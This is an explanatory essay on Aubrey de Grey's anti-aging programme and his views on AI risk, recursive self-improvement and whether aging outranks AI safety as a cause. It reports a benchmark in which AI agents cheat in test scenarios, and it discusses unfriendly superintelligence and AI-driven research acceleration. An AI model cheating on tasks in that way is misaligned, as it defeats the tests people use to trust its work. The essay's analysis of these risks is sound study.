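# Aubrey de Grey on AI risk and the priority of defeating aging

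## Who de Grey is and the two turning points he compares

Aubrey de Grey, born in London in 1963, is a biomedical gerontologist who works on medical treatments for aging. He began his career in artificial intelligence (AI). He holds that aging is the world's most important problem and that medicine can defeat it. He has also advised the Singularity Institute, the first organisation devoted to the danger from machines smarter than people. His work bears on whether money and talent should go first to making AI safe or to ending aging, a question that divides people who try to do good on a large scale.

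### From AI to aging

De Grey graduated in computer science from Cambridge in 1985 and went into AI research. He worked at the home-computer firm Sinclair Research, then at his own start-up, where he tried to develop a program that could prove other programs correct. According to LEV Foundation, the charity he now runs, he hoped that machine learning and robotics would free people from dirty, dangerous and dull jobs. In 1991 he married Adelaide Carpenter, a fruit fly geneticist, and began to learn biology from her. He told the biotech executive Yuri Deigin, in *Dr. Aubrey de Grey*, that he had always considered aging the world's most important problem and had assumed that biologists were working hard on it. In the early 1990s he discovered that hardly any were, and he thought those few were making little progress. He changed fields, completing the switch in 1995 by his own account. Cambridge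 gave him a doctorate in biology in 2000 for a book on mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy.

De Grey has helped to found three charities. The Methuselah Foundation began as a prize society that the entrepreneur David Gobel incorporated in 2001. Gobel and de Grey gave it its present name in 2003, and it offered money to whoever could keep a laboratory mouse alive longest. One winning mouse lived almost five years. In 2009 de Grey co-founded the SENS Research Foundation to do laboratory work on his own plan for repairing the body, and he gave it more than $10 million from an inheritance. He was its chief science officer until 2021, when two founders of longevity companies accused him of sexual harassment. An outside investigator concluded that he had made inappropriate remarks to both women, did not substantiate various other allegations, and judged that he had interfered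 with the inquiry by trying to reach one of the women through a third party. De Grey has said he believed that phase of the inquiry was over. The board removed him. New Atlas reported that in 2022 the foundation said his conduct showed poor judgment but that he was "not a sexual predator". De Grey calls the affair a hatchet job.

In October 2022 he started LEV Foundation, which tests combinations of repair therapies in mice. Its *Team & Advisors* page lists him as president and chief science officer. The foundation's biography of him leaves out the removal.

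### Aging as damage, and the speed at which medicine must repair it

De Grey defines aging as the lifelong build-up of molecular and cellular damage caused by the chemistry that keeps the body alive. This damage eventually leads to disease and death. He told Deigin that some cars still run after a hundred years, although their makers probably meant them to last ten, because their owners kept repairing them. He proposed to maintain people the same way, by periodically clearing away the damage while leaving the body's chemistry alone.

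The plan dates from a sleepless night in June 2000, after a workshop with other gerontologists in California. De Grey decided that all the damage fell into seven classes and that each class had, in principle, a general repair. Doctors would supply stem cells to replace dead cells that the body does not replace itself. Cells that multiply out of control, as in cancer, would lose the machinery they need to keep dividing. Mutations in mitochondria would matter less if the cell's nucleus carried spare copies of the thirteen protein genes at risk. Drugs or other targeted treatments would kill worn-out cells that do not die on their own. *Appendix C: Strategies for Radically Increasing the Human Healthspan*, a summary of the scheme, also gives remedies for the remaining three classes: specialised molecules for stiffened tissue, the immune system for waste that collects between cells, and new enzymes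 for waste that collects inside them. De Grey named the plan Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, or SENS.

Other gerontologists were mostly hostile at first. In 2005, 28 scientists objected in *EMBO Reports* that none of the proposed therapies had ever lengthened the life of any organism. The judges of a contest that offered a prize for refuting SENS decided that no entrant had disproved it, but that its proponents had not made a compelling case either. His standing has since risen. The journalist Tad Friend (2025), in *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It*, likens him to Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift before anyone could explain how continents might move.

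De Grey goes further and says that "The Hallmarks of Aging", a widely cited 2013 review, makes much the same argument he had made eleven years earlier. That seems too strong. *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging*, a 2025 paper, treats the two as competing frameworks, with the hallmarks classifying the processes that drive decline and SENS proposing to repair the results. A biologist can therefore accept the hallmarks and still doubt the proposed repairs.

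SENS therapies need only keep damage below a harmful level, since young adults already carry some without ill effects. In an interview quoted in Fight Aging!'s *An Interview With Aubrey de Grey*, de Grey concedes that complete repair may take many decades or even centuries, but partial repair gives people more time for better repair to be developed.

In one hypothetical case, a 60-year-old woman receives a first set of therapies that clears much of her damage, but not the kinds that are hardest to repair. This gives her thirty years, so she will be 90 before her body is again in the state of an untreated 60-year-old's. The same therapies would then help her much less, because they cannot repair most of the damage that is left. But researchers will have had thirty years to work on that damage. If they can repair enough of it to give her thirty more years, she will be 120 before she is biologically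 60 for the third time. If they need forty-five years instead of thirty, she will be 105, with the body of a 75-year-old, when the new therapies arrive, and she may not live that long.

Longevity escape velocity (LEV) is de Grey's name for the minimum speed at which this works. At that speed, medicine postpones aging as fast as time passes. His first version, from *Escape Velocity* (2004), used death rates. An 80-year-old is more than sixty times as likely to die in the coming year as a 20-year-old. That is an average rise of about 7% for each year of age, though the rise is steeper in later life. If medicine cut the death rate at every age by enough each year to offset this rise, a person's risk would stay level as they aged. De Grey put the necessary cut at about 10% a year.

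People who no longer aged would still die eventually. If their risk of death stayed at one in a thousand each year, they would live a thousand years on average. Steele (2026), in *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)*, points out that bus accidents and asteroid impacts could still kill them. Steele also notes that biologists still dispute whether human lifespan has a fundamental limit.

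### The singularity and friendly AI

The singularity is a predicted point at which technological progress, driven by machines smarter than people, becomes too fast to foresee. The statistician I. J. Good made the basic argument in 1965, and the philosopher David Chalmers quotes him in *The Singularity* (2010). Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and its successors would be better still. De Grey uses "recursively self-improving" for a system that understands its own workings well enough to improve itself in this way. In a 2006 talk, published as *Aubrey talk on Longevity and the Singularity transcribed* (2007), he distinguished the leap in the rate of progress from the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence. He thought people treat the two as one only because self-improvement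 looks like the way to get such intelligence and would be very fast. Friendly AI is the older name for a self-improving system that reliably keeps goals good for people. De Grey acknowledged that nobody knew in 2006 whether such a system was possible.

De Grey has made his case for aging research to members of the effective altruism movement, who compare causes by how much good an extra dollar or hour of work does in each. Many of them give priority to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and regard AI as a leading source of it.

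### The Methuselarity

De Grey compared the singularity with his own turning point, the Methuselarity, in *The Singularity and the Methuselarity* (2009), an essay for a volume on the future of health edited by Renata Bushko. The Methuselarity is when medicine first reaches longevity escape velocity, and is named after Methuselah, the biblical patriarch who lived 969 years. De Grey writes in the essay as though he were coining the word, but he told the magazine *h+* the same year that "someone" had recently thought of it. Part of that interview survives in Fight Aging!'s *Interview With Aubrey de Grey at h+ Magazine*.

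The essay's central point is that the two turning points have opposite requirements for the progress that follows. Once medicine has passed the Methuselarity, it can improve more and more slowly and still keep people's risk of death from rising.

A toy calculation, with illustrative numbers that are not de Grey's, shows why. In it, damage builds up by one unit a year, and people stay healthy as long as they carry no more than 50 units. A person therefore needs therapies that can clear half of a lifetime's damage at age 100, three quarters at 200 and seven eighths at 400. Each time the person's age doubles, the share of damage that medicine cannot repair must halve, but researchers have one century to achieve the halving needed by age 200 and two more centuries to achieve the next. The unrepairable share must shrink by about 1% a year when the patient is 100, but by only 0.1% a year when the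 patient is 1,000. Because the required rate of progress is highest at the start, de Grey can treat the Methuselarity as something that happens once. If researchers keep up the pace that got them to that point, their margin of safety widens.

A singularity is the reverse, because it requires progress to keep accelerating. If machines double in ability after two years, again after one year, again after six months, and so on, with each doubling taking half as long as the last, then infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the pace instead settles at one doubling every two years, the result is ordinary exponential growth, which is still impressive but has no point beyond which nobody can see.

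The weak spot in the medical half of the comparison is the assumption that the leftover damage behaves like a single quantity that researchers can gradually reduce. De Grey conceded in the 2006 talk that for some kinds of damage the body is only as strong as its weakest link. If one unrepaired class is enough to kill everybody at 130, clearing nine tenths of everything else will not get anyone past that age. Nobody has lived that long, so nobody knows what such a class might be. A falling requirement also helps little if the work gets harder faster than the requirement falls. Eric Verdin, who heads the Buck Institute for Research on Aging in California, told Friend that the biological problems become exponentially harder the deeper one goes. Whether the margin widens or closes depends on whether he or de Grey is right about that, and algebra cannot settle it.

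De Grey nonetheless told *h+* that escape velocity is "far LESS speculative" than the nearer goal of adding thirty years of healthy life. Taken literally, this cannot be right, because reaching escape velocity requires first gaining something like those thirty years, so it cannot be more likely than that first step. For example, if the first step has a 50% chance and the rest has a 90% chance once the first step is done, the chance of both is 45%. De Grey must mean that once the first therapies work, the rest is very likely to follow.

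He bases this on the history of flight, which he discusses in *The Unmasking of True Human Nature* (2009), his answer to the website Edge's question of what would change everything. Engineers failed for centuries to get off the ground, and people who confidently predicted when it would happen were wrong. After the breakthrough, improvement was quick and smooth. He concludes that breakthroughs are unpredictable but refinements are "remarkably predictable". He says aircraft stopped improving so dramatically after Concorde because people could not be bothered, and that progress speeds up only while somebody wants it badly enough. He expects every technology to reach that plateau eventually, when people are content with what they have and progress becomes fitful and ever slower. He does not expect boredom to stop the postponement of aging.

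This gives him a reason to trust the Methuselarity more than the singularity, but the reason applies best to a singularity that comes from a general acceleration, which people must fund and drive. A self-improving machine would not depend on public enthusiasm in the same way, and in 2006 de Grey had said that AI research was cheap enough to proceed without the kind of public effort that the moon landings took.

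### Which would change human life more

De Grey's remarks on this vary. In 2006 he called escape velocity "a rather less dramatic phenomenon" than the singularity. In the *h+* interview he described the defeat of aging as one event among many in the progress of technology, "albeit a particularly momentous one". In the Edge answer he named three technologies that might transform the world (self-improving software, machines that build copies of themselves atom by atom, and medicine that adds decades of healthy life) and declined to rank any of them first, partly because each would speed up the others.

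Still, his premises support a decent case that the Methuselarity would be the bigger change in the human condition. Every society so far has arranged work, family and inheritance around people declining and dying on a rough timetable, which the Methuselarity would remove and a faster flow of inventions might not. De Grey also expected upheaval well before any therapy existed, as soon as people began to believe they might not have to die of aging.

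The obvious objection is that a singularity could end the human condition altogether. Vernor Vinge predicted in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993) that the human era would end shortly after the creation of superhuman intelligence. An event that leaves no people alters human life more than one that lets people live for a thousand years. The essay's contrast between falling and rising rates of progress does not answer this objection, because it concerns progress for people who are still there to benefit. De Grey does mention extinction in his Edge answer, where he writes that any of the three technologies could prove decisive if they do not wipe everyone out first. He adds that, unlike the astronomer Martin Rees, he thinks this unlikely, but he offers no argument for that opinion. Three years earlier he had told the Singularity Institute's audience that the "real big deal" about the singularity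 was its negative side.

A friendly singularity also poses a problem for the ranking. De Grey told *h+* that he strongly supports research on full-blown AI, since computers much smarter than people might solve the trickier problems of aging far sooner than people could. If they did, the Methuselarity would be one of the singularity's effects, and could hardly rank above it.

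## What he has said about the danger of superintelligence

A singularity would have to be friendly to cure aging, and de Grey took the risk of an unfriendly one seriously early on. He gave his 2006 talk at a Singularity Summit that the Singularity Institute held with Stanford University's Symbolic Systems Program. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, had circulated the invitation, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* (2006). De Grey spoke as one of the institute's advisers, and said it wanted him partly for his years in AI research and partly for his skill at getting press attention. He did not feel qualified to judge anyone's forecast of when a singularity would come.

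De Grey said that machines that became extraordinarily intelligent very quickly "may not like us terribly much" and might decide that people were not important. He could describe friendliness by its results, which are that the machines do not kill everybody and that they defend people against things that might. But a programmer needs an algorithm, and de Grey did not know whether anyone could turn this intuition into one.

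De Grey was also unsure that a singularity would be a good thing. He said that progress at a pace human brains can manage might be best, and that there might be such a thing as "too fast". He backed the institute anyway, because somebody careless might build an AI that "wipes us all out", and the institute hoped to build a friendly one before that happened. His position is coherent, but it depends heavily on friendly AI being possible. If it is impossible, building an AI first would not protect people, and they are safe only if everyone refrains from building one. De Grey raised the possibility of such restraint, saying that people should arguably have thought harder before they invented nuclear weapons, and that they might decide against a new technology before it is too late.

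Three years later the worry had faded. In his 2009 Edge answer, de Grey called self-improving software likely and expected superintelligent computers to help protect people from asteroids and nearby supernovae. By 2015 he suspected that no such software could exist.

### A theorem that nobody has found

In *When Is A Minion Not A Minion?*, his answer to Edge's 2015 question about machines that think, de Grey (2015) called the need to work humanity's second-worst problem and said AI researchers should aim for robots with enough common sense to take over the work. He saw no good reason to aim for machines that outdo people at everything. Such machines might drift towards goals that people dislike, and research on keeping them friendly had made "precious little progress". But his main objection was that recursive self-improvement was probably mathematically impossible.

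Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. De Grey suspects that a similar proof would show that no program can write a better program, under some measure of complexity that nobody has yet discovered. By that measure, whatever a program writes might always be simpler than the program itself.

The analogy is weaker than it looks, because Turing's theorem rules out only a program that succeeds in every case, and programmers still have tools that give the right answer in many cases. The equivalent for self-improvement would be a theorem that no program can recognise every improvement, and a program could still find many of them. In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* (2015), a survey of possible obstacles, Yampolskiy cites a similar result, Rice's theorem, by which no general test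 can tell whether an arbitrary program has a property such as being very intelligent. But a program that improves itself does not have to judge arbitrary programs and can stick to designs it knows how to test. Yampolskiy adds that testing would still be hard, because a change that helps with chess may hurt at poker, and nobody knows how to measure intelligence far above the human level.

The best support for de Grey comes from a measure that mathematicians already have. The Kolmogorov complexity of a program, written K, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Suppose that a program P, with no outside information, prints a program Q. Then "run P" is a recipe for Q, so Q can be more complex than P only by the few symbols that the instruction takes up:

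K(Q) ≤ K(P) + c

where c is a small constant. The computer scientist Matt Mahoney extended this to a long line of descendants. By Yampolskiy's account, Mahoney proved that the complexity of the nth program in the line grows no faster than the logarithm of n. The reason is simple. Anyone who has the first program needs only the number n to regenerate the nth, and it takes about log₂ n bits to write n down. After a million rounds of rewriting, the descendant can have gained only about twenty bits, plus a constant.

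De Grey complained that, as far as he knew, nobody was really working on such a measure, though a few people were. Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, had asked a mailing list for a simulation in which agents make themselves smarter without outside hints or an outside judge of which agents are fittest.

### Why a limit on complexity is not a limit on ability

Kolmogorov complexity is a poor measure of what a program can do. A file of random noise has nearly the maximum complexity for its length, yet it is useless. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined the opposite case, a 400-bit program that simulates a universe in which life evolves and builds civilisations spanning galaxies. The civilisations and everything they have learned would have a combined complexity of no more than 400 bits, but they would be better at mathematics than the code was before anybody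 ran it.

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, is a real example. One commenter under *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self*, a LessWrong post that answers a similar impossibility argument, compares AlphaZero after one practice game with AlphaZero after 10²⁰ of them. The source code is identical except for about four characters that set the number of games, so the two have almost the same complexity, but anyone who wants a strong opponent right away would do better to choose the second. The measure ignores how long a program must run before it performs well, which matters enormously in practice. A program that rewrote itself to run a thousand times faster, or paid for a million copies of itself to work together, would gain hardly any complexity.

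A defender of de Grey could fairly object that self-play is not recursive, since people wrote AlphaZero's learning method and it stays the same however many games the program plays. AlphaZero therefore does not prove that recursive self-improvement is possible, but it does show that a program can make itself much better without outside information, which the suspected theorem would have to rule out.

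Yampolskiy also sketches a proof by contradiction. If a program that cannot solve a certain problem rewrites itself and then solves it, the rewriting was part of its solution, so it could solve the problem all along. This argument merely credits the original program with everything the rewritten one does. Yudkowsky mocks the same reasoning by remarking that Einstein's mother must then have been quite a physicist.

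Yudkowsky also argues that the halting problem leaves programs a great deal of room to improve themselves. At most, a program can solve the halting problem for all programs up to roughly its own size, and actual programs are far below that limit. He would be astonished to find a 500-state machine that could do it for every machine of up to 50 states. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* describes a machine that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is worth making. The machine might never find proofs for many useful changes, so it is a poor blueprint for a working AI, but the idea is not contradictory.

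De Grey wrote that the argument for his theorem "isn't anywhere near iron-clad enough to give true reassurance", and called it a start. Someone who was 80% sure of it would still have to plan for the 20% chance that it was wrong.

### Learning from the world

De Grey sees an obvious way round his theorem, since programs can learn from the outside world. He claims that such learning gives only "iterative" improvement, which adds to what a machine can do, whereas recursive improvement would change how it decides what to do. He finds the iterative kind far less frightening. This is a good distinction, but it does not depend on where the information comes from. A program might try two learning methods on real data, keep the better one and use it to search for a third. It would then have used outside information to improve its own method, which is recursive improvement by his definition.

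He also claims that this kind of learning must stop at the human level because machines as smart as humanity, he writes, "won't have any new information to learn". Humanity is a counterexample, since it keeps making discoveries. AlphaZero also became better than the best human players without studying any human games.

The mathematics of 2026 is even harder to reconcile with the ceiling. In October OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. That month it also released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answer to hard optimisation problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof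 introduces a completely new construction. The models had learned a great deal from human mathematicians, but they cannot have learned these proofs that way, because no human had found them.

Mathematics is a favourable case, however, because its theorems follow from axioms that everybody already has, so computing can take the place of observing. The commenter who brought up AlphaZero under the LessWrong post also points out that no successor, however intelligent, can work out whether a hidden coin landed heads or tails. Much of biology likewise has to be observed, and de Grey makes this point about AI in medicine. Part of his claim is therefore right, since a machine can learn about living cells only as fast as somebody runs the experiments. But that limits how fast machines learn about some subjects, and doesn't imply that they will stop at the human level.

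### AI that does AI research

If programs could not produce better programs, AI should be of little use in AI research. The evaluation group METR tests this by timing skilled people on tasks, then finding the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. The best public models had reached 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

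Other results in the same update support sceptics. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A program that cannot tell which research questions are worth asking will struggle to direct its own improvement. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, found better judgement on a narrower job. They let Claude Opus 5.5 choose experiments and draw conclusions in eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task.

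METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to measuring the loop itself. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

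These findings do not show a program improving itself on its own. People still run the companies, and the research constantly draws on outside data and experiments. De Grey could therefore call the whole process iterative, but then his theorem, even if someone proved it, would not protect anyone, because no AI company proposes to isolate its models from the world.

A doubled pace also doesn't show that the acceleration feeds on itself. Suppose that each generation of AI would take people a year to develop without AI help. If AI halves that time for every generation, ten generations take five years. If each new generation halves the time again, all ten arrive within a year. A single measured doubling is consistent with both cases. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out the second case and gets superintelligence within a year, but calls this a naive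 extrapolation. The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle how fast the loop runs, but it makes de Grey's suspicion that there can be no loop very hard to maintain.

### Minions and their lists

De Grey also proposed a safeguard in case he was wrong about the mathematics. He would build only "minions", machines that can work from very incomplete information but must choose among methods that people have specified in advance. A minion may "know" that copying itself would speed up a job, but it will not consider doing so unless copying is on its list. De Grey claims that because the list specifies what the machine may do, rather than everything it may not, designers can safely rule out "method creep", and recursive self-improvement along with it.

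This plainly works for simple machines. A dishwasher is a minion, and it doesn't invent new methods. It is harder to apply to the work he wanted to hand over, because companies pay for AI agents largely to find ways of doing a job that nobody had written down. If the one item on an agent's list is permission to run any command on a computer, the list allows nearly everything a computer can do. A tighter list may not help much either, since harmless steps can combine into a method that the designers never thought of.

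*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports how often agents without such a list cheat in 25 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. If anything, these results support de Grey's fear of machines that choose their own methods. They don't refute him, because the agents tested are not minions. The results also suggest that developers can reduce method creep by training models to behave, though this works unevenly and never quite eliminates it. A strict list might eliminate it, but would make the agent much less useful.

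De Grey's proposal has a deeper problem, which follows from his own claim that people will eventually develop any possible technology that anyone thinks desirable. If he is right, somebody will build the open-ended kind too, however many minions other people build. He had warned about this careless builder in 2006, and the minion essay offers no defence against that builder except the theorem.

### Machines that are aware of their goals

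De Grey said he was "absolutely" worried about a different problem, what people would owe to creative machines. He thinks people make moral judgements by asking what they would want for themselves, and that this already works badly for animals. Machines could differ from people far more than animals differ from one another. His example is the right to have children when resources are scarce. Economic incentives produce a tolerable compromise among humans, but he cannot see what compromise would work for beings that could copy themselves almost without limit.

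The list of permitted methods is also supposed to prevent this problem. De Grey defines awareness of a goal as having an open-ended range of ways to pursue it, which a minion lacks. This works as a definition of flexibility, but it seems to miss what most people care about here. A chicken knows few ways to get its grain, yet people worry about chickens because they can suffer. A minion might conceivably suffer too, and a machine that keeps inventing new methods might feel nothing.

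De Grey wanted people to work out the rights of thinking machines early and try their conclusions on machines that were only slightly aware. He predicted that this would fail completely and hoped the failure might persuade researchers to stop. By his definition, many of the agents on sale in 2026 are at least slightly aware of their goals, and their makers are still building them.

De Grey's recent interviews spend much more time on what AI can do for biology than on its dangers. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Peter McCormack that ran well over an hour, the chapter called "AlphaFold, AGI and AI Risk" lasts less than three minutes. McCormack's summary mentions only de Grey's argument that AI cannot replace missing biological experiments. On George Monty's TrueLife podcast, AI came up as a way to find patterns in people's experiments on themselves, and neither man raised its dangers.

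## Why he ranks aging first, and how effective altruists answer

Effective altruists usually compare causes by how much harm a problem does (scale), how far extra work would reduce it (tractability), and how little work others are doing on it (neglectedness). In a 2019 EA Global talk, published as *Rejuvenation Technology*, De Grey used much the same terms to argue for prioritizing work against aging. He called aging the world's biggest problem "by a good distance". He also claimed that scientists understand it well enough for money to bring a cure closer, and that charity must pay for the parts of the work that investors avoid.

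### Deaths, and the years before them

De Grey's daily death toll varies, mainly because he counts different things. About 150,000 people die each day of all causes, and about 100,000 of them die of aging. In a 2017 question session, excerpted in Fight Aging!'s *Highlights from Yesterday's /r/futurology AMA with Aubrey de Grey*, he estimated that a cure would prevent 40 million deaths a year, or about 110,000 a day. Only the two lower figures belong in an argument for curing aging, since a cure would not stop malaria or car crashes.

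The lower figures include heart disease, most cancers and Alzheimer's. De Grey told Big Think that everyone would get these if they didn't die of something else first. Calling them diseases rather than aging doesn't change the toll, which depends on whether repairing the damage would prevent these deaths. If repair left most cancers untouched, the true figure would be lower.

In the 2019 talk, he said the suffering before death matters more than the death itself. Aging kills slowly, through years of physical and mental decline that also distress the person's family. He added that this is no longer a problem only for rich countries, since every country outside sub-Saharan Africa had an average lifespan of at least 60. This part of his case is easy to accept because it holds even if nobody ever lives to 150. However, his best-known estimate of what a donation achieves counts only deaths, not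 this suffering.

### A life for $2.50

De Grey told Deigin in 2018 that a billion dollars would bring the defeat of aging forward by about ten years and save perhaps 400 million lives. At 40 million deaths a year, the sum is:

$1 billion ÷ (10 years × 40 million lives a year) = $2.50 a life

Three years earlier, in Future Timeline's *An interview with aging and longevity expert Aubrey de Grey* (2015), he had made a similar estimate. He put the cost at about $2 a life, or arguably a few cents, because each person saved would gain many more years than someone saved in the usual way.

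De Grey said in 2017 that moving a cure for aging from 2050 to 2049 would save as many people as moving it from 2030 to 2029. Emanuele Ascani argues in *A general framework for evaluating aging research. Part 1*, a post on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, that it also doesn't matter much how slowly the treatments spread. If they take twenty years to reach everyone, an earlier start shifts that whole period earlier, and the same number of people benefit.

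The number of deaths is fairly reliable, but the ten-year figure is a guess. De Grey told Deigin that with a billion dollars in the bank, researchers would do three years' worth of work in the first year, two years' worth in the second and one and a half in the third, "and so on". The extra money matters less each year because progress would have attracted other donors anyway. Those figures are gains of two years, one year and half a year. If the gains keep halving, they add up to four years, not ten, which would mean 160 million lives at $6.25 each.

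When Ascani later asked for his reasoning, de Grey gave a different derivation. He reckoned that LEV was about twenty years away with the money and thirty without it. He conceded that his estimate of how much the money would speed up research was "highly subjective" and based on seeing projects that his foundation had to delay or turn down.

De Grey's estimate could be too optimistic by a factor of 2,000 and still match malaria nets on lives saved per dollar, since preventing a death with nets costs something like $5,500. For his estimate to be right, each dollar must bring the defeat of aging forward by about a third of a second, and nobody has a way to measure that.

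### The 80,000 Hours interview

De Grey compared his cause with AI risk most directly in *Living to 1000*, an undated interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good. Its archive lists the interview under April 2012. The interviewer asked whether de Grey's foundation or the Singularity Institute deserved priority when resources were limited, and cited an argument from Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute. Muehlhauser held that AI might be one of the first technologies able to destroy humanity, and that a well-made AI could also prevent other disasters.

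De Grey replied that he had "never been convinced" that killing everyone at once was all that much worse than killing 150,000 people a day. The only difference he could see was that more people would live in the long run, "but so what?" He added that aging also made people ill for years before it killed them. The 150,000 figure covers deaths from all causes, and a cure for aging would prevent only about two thirds of them.

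He thought AI also deserved donors' attention, because AI "done right" would solve every other technological problem, including aging. But he expected a good deal of progress against aging before "proper AI" arrived, so he thought pursuing both as aggressively as possible would save the most lives.

This is an evasive answer to someone with one donation to make. It works better as advice to a whole society, particularly given his estimate that returns on research like his would diminish above about $100 million a year. Beyond that point, by his own account, another dollar might do more good elsewhere.

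The interviewer also asked him to compare a $25 donation with $25 given to the Against Malaria Foundation, which would buy very roughly one year of healthy life. De Grey first said only that early-stage research does more good per dollar than delivering existing treatments. When pressed for a number, he said "I guess the answer has to be infinite," because saving a child from malaria adds a finite number of years, while defeating aging adds an indefinite number.

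Assigning infinite value to defeating aging confuses an indefinite lifespan with an infinite one, since people who don't age would still die eventually, after perhaps a thousand years on average. An infinite value would also leave de Grey no basis for ranking aging first. A child saved from malaria, or anyone saved from an AI catastrophe, might live long enough to benefit from the cure. Any donation with some chance of keeping a person alive until then would also have infinite value, so nobody could rank one above another.

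The interviewer suggested that if people change gradually, the person alive in 500 years may be somebody else, in whom today's person has no stake. De Grey answered that however long people live, they will always care what happens to them tomorrow, so medicine that keeps them healthy is just forward planning. His answer explains why people would want each further day when it came, but it doesn't quite show that they should care now about a day five centuries away.

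### People who would never be born

Many effective altruists would respond to the question "so what?" by pointing to future generations. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asks readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the wars was far greater, because the survivors of the first could rebuild, and civilisation might then last for millions of years. De Grey's comparison has the same structure, since the daily deaths from aging leave people to carry on and extinction would not.

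Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, put numbers on this in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He supposed that each of the roughly 10¹³ stars in our supercluster of galaxies could support ten billion people, for a total of 10²³ people at a time. Every second of delay in settling those stars would then lose more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speeding up technology. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is ten million years, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. Anyone who accepts this argument would give de Grey's ten years very little weight.

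De Grey's reply makes sense on a person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. On this view, people who are never born miss nothing. Many people find this natural, and Bostrom's trillions of hypothetical settlers may make it seem more so. But as Bostrom notes, almost any large action changes which sperm meets which egg, and so changes who is born later. The view therefore implies, awkwardly, that someone who buried poison today that leaked in 2300 would have wronged nobody, because the victims would never have lived without the burial.

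The person-affecting view also limits de Grey's claim that the date of the cure doesn't matter. If researchers moved the cure from 2050 to 2049, most of the people they saved would be alive today. Hardly any would be if they moved it from 2250 to 2249, so a strict version of the view would give almost no reason to do it.

De Grey's only defence of the view was his question. Bostrom has since worked through its implications in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), but he wrote in the paper's LessWrong discussion that he wouldn't endorse the view all things considered, and that it may be one component of a more plausible ethics.

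### Counting only people alive today

Even if de Grey is right to set future generations aside, extinction would kill about 8.3 billion people at once. At 150,000 deaths a day, it would take about 150 years for that many people to die.

Bringing the cure forward by one year saves 40 million people, about half a percent of 8.3 billion, so it is worth as much as cutting the risk of extinction by half a percentage point. If a billion dollars brings the cure forward by ten years, the same sum spent on AI safety would have to cut the risk by almost five percentage points to do as well. Few people who work on AI safety would promise that. But if the billion brings the cure forward by only one month, AI safety spending would have to cut the risk by just 0.04 of a percentage point, which is much easier to believe. So even without counting future generations, the ranking depends on guesses about how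 much money can speed up the cure and how much it can reduce the risk of extinction, and de Grey calls his own guess highly subjective.

Counting deaths is a crude measure, however, because extinction would kill children as well as the old. Bostrom assumed that each living person would lose about 40 years on average, or roughly 330 billion years in total. If each of the 40 million people saved by a year's progress gains a thousand years, they gain 40 billion years. By this measure, a year's progress seems to be worth an extra 12 percentage points of extinction risk.

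This calculation is skewed because it assumes long lives only for the people saved from aging. In 2015 de Grey put the chance of reaching practical immortality at 60% for a 40-year-old and 90% for a 10-year-old. If 60% of the people now alive would otherwise live another thousand years, they would lose about five trillion years of life to extinction, fifteen times the earlier figure. The break-even point then drops from 12 percentage points to about 0.8. The more likely people alive today are to escape aging, as de Grey expects, the more years they stand to lose if an AI kills them first.

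In 2003, Bostrom argued that if nobody now alive could expect a hugely extended life, someone who cared only about existing people should treat extinction as one of several very large problems, comparable to poverty or disease. If there is a real chance of such a life, that person must weigh the danger of dying of old age against the danger of dying in a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours goes further and says that risks from AI and engineered diseases would plausibly stay at the top of its list even if only living people counted. That view assumes that AI able to transform the world could arrive by 2030. De Grey had doubts about recursive self-improvement, which gave him a reason to see less danger in such AI.

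### Whether the money would work

De Grey said in 2019 that effective altruists had often told him that biologists understand aging too poorly for his foundation's spending to be much better than random. Several gerontologists had made a harsher case in *Life Extension Pseudoscience and the SENS Plan*, their entry in a contest to refute SENS. MIT's magazine *Technology Review* ran the contest with de Grey's cooperation. He wrote a rebuttal to each entry, and five outside experts, including the geneticist Craig Venter, judged the results. De Grey told 80,000 Hours that "naturally" no entry had persuaded them.

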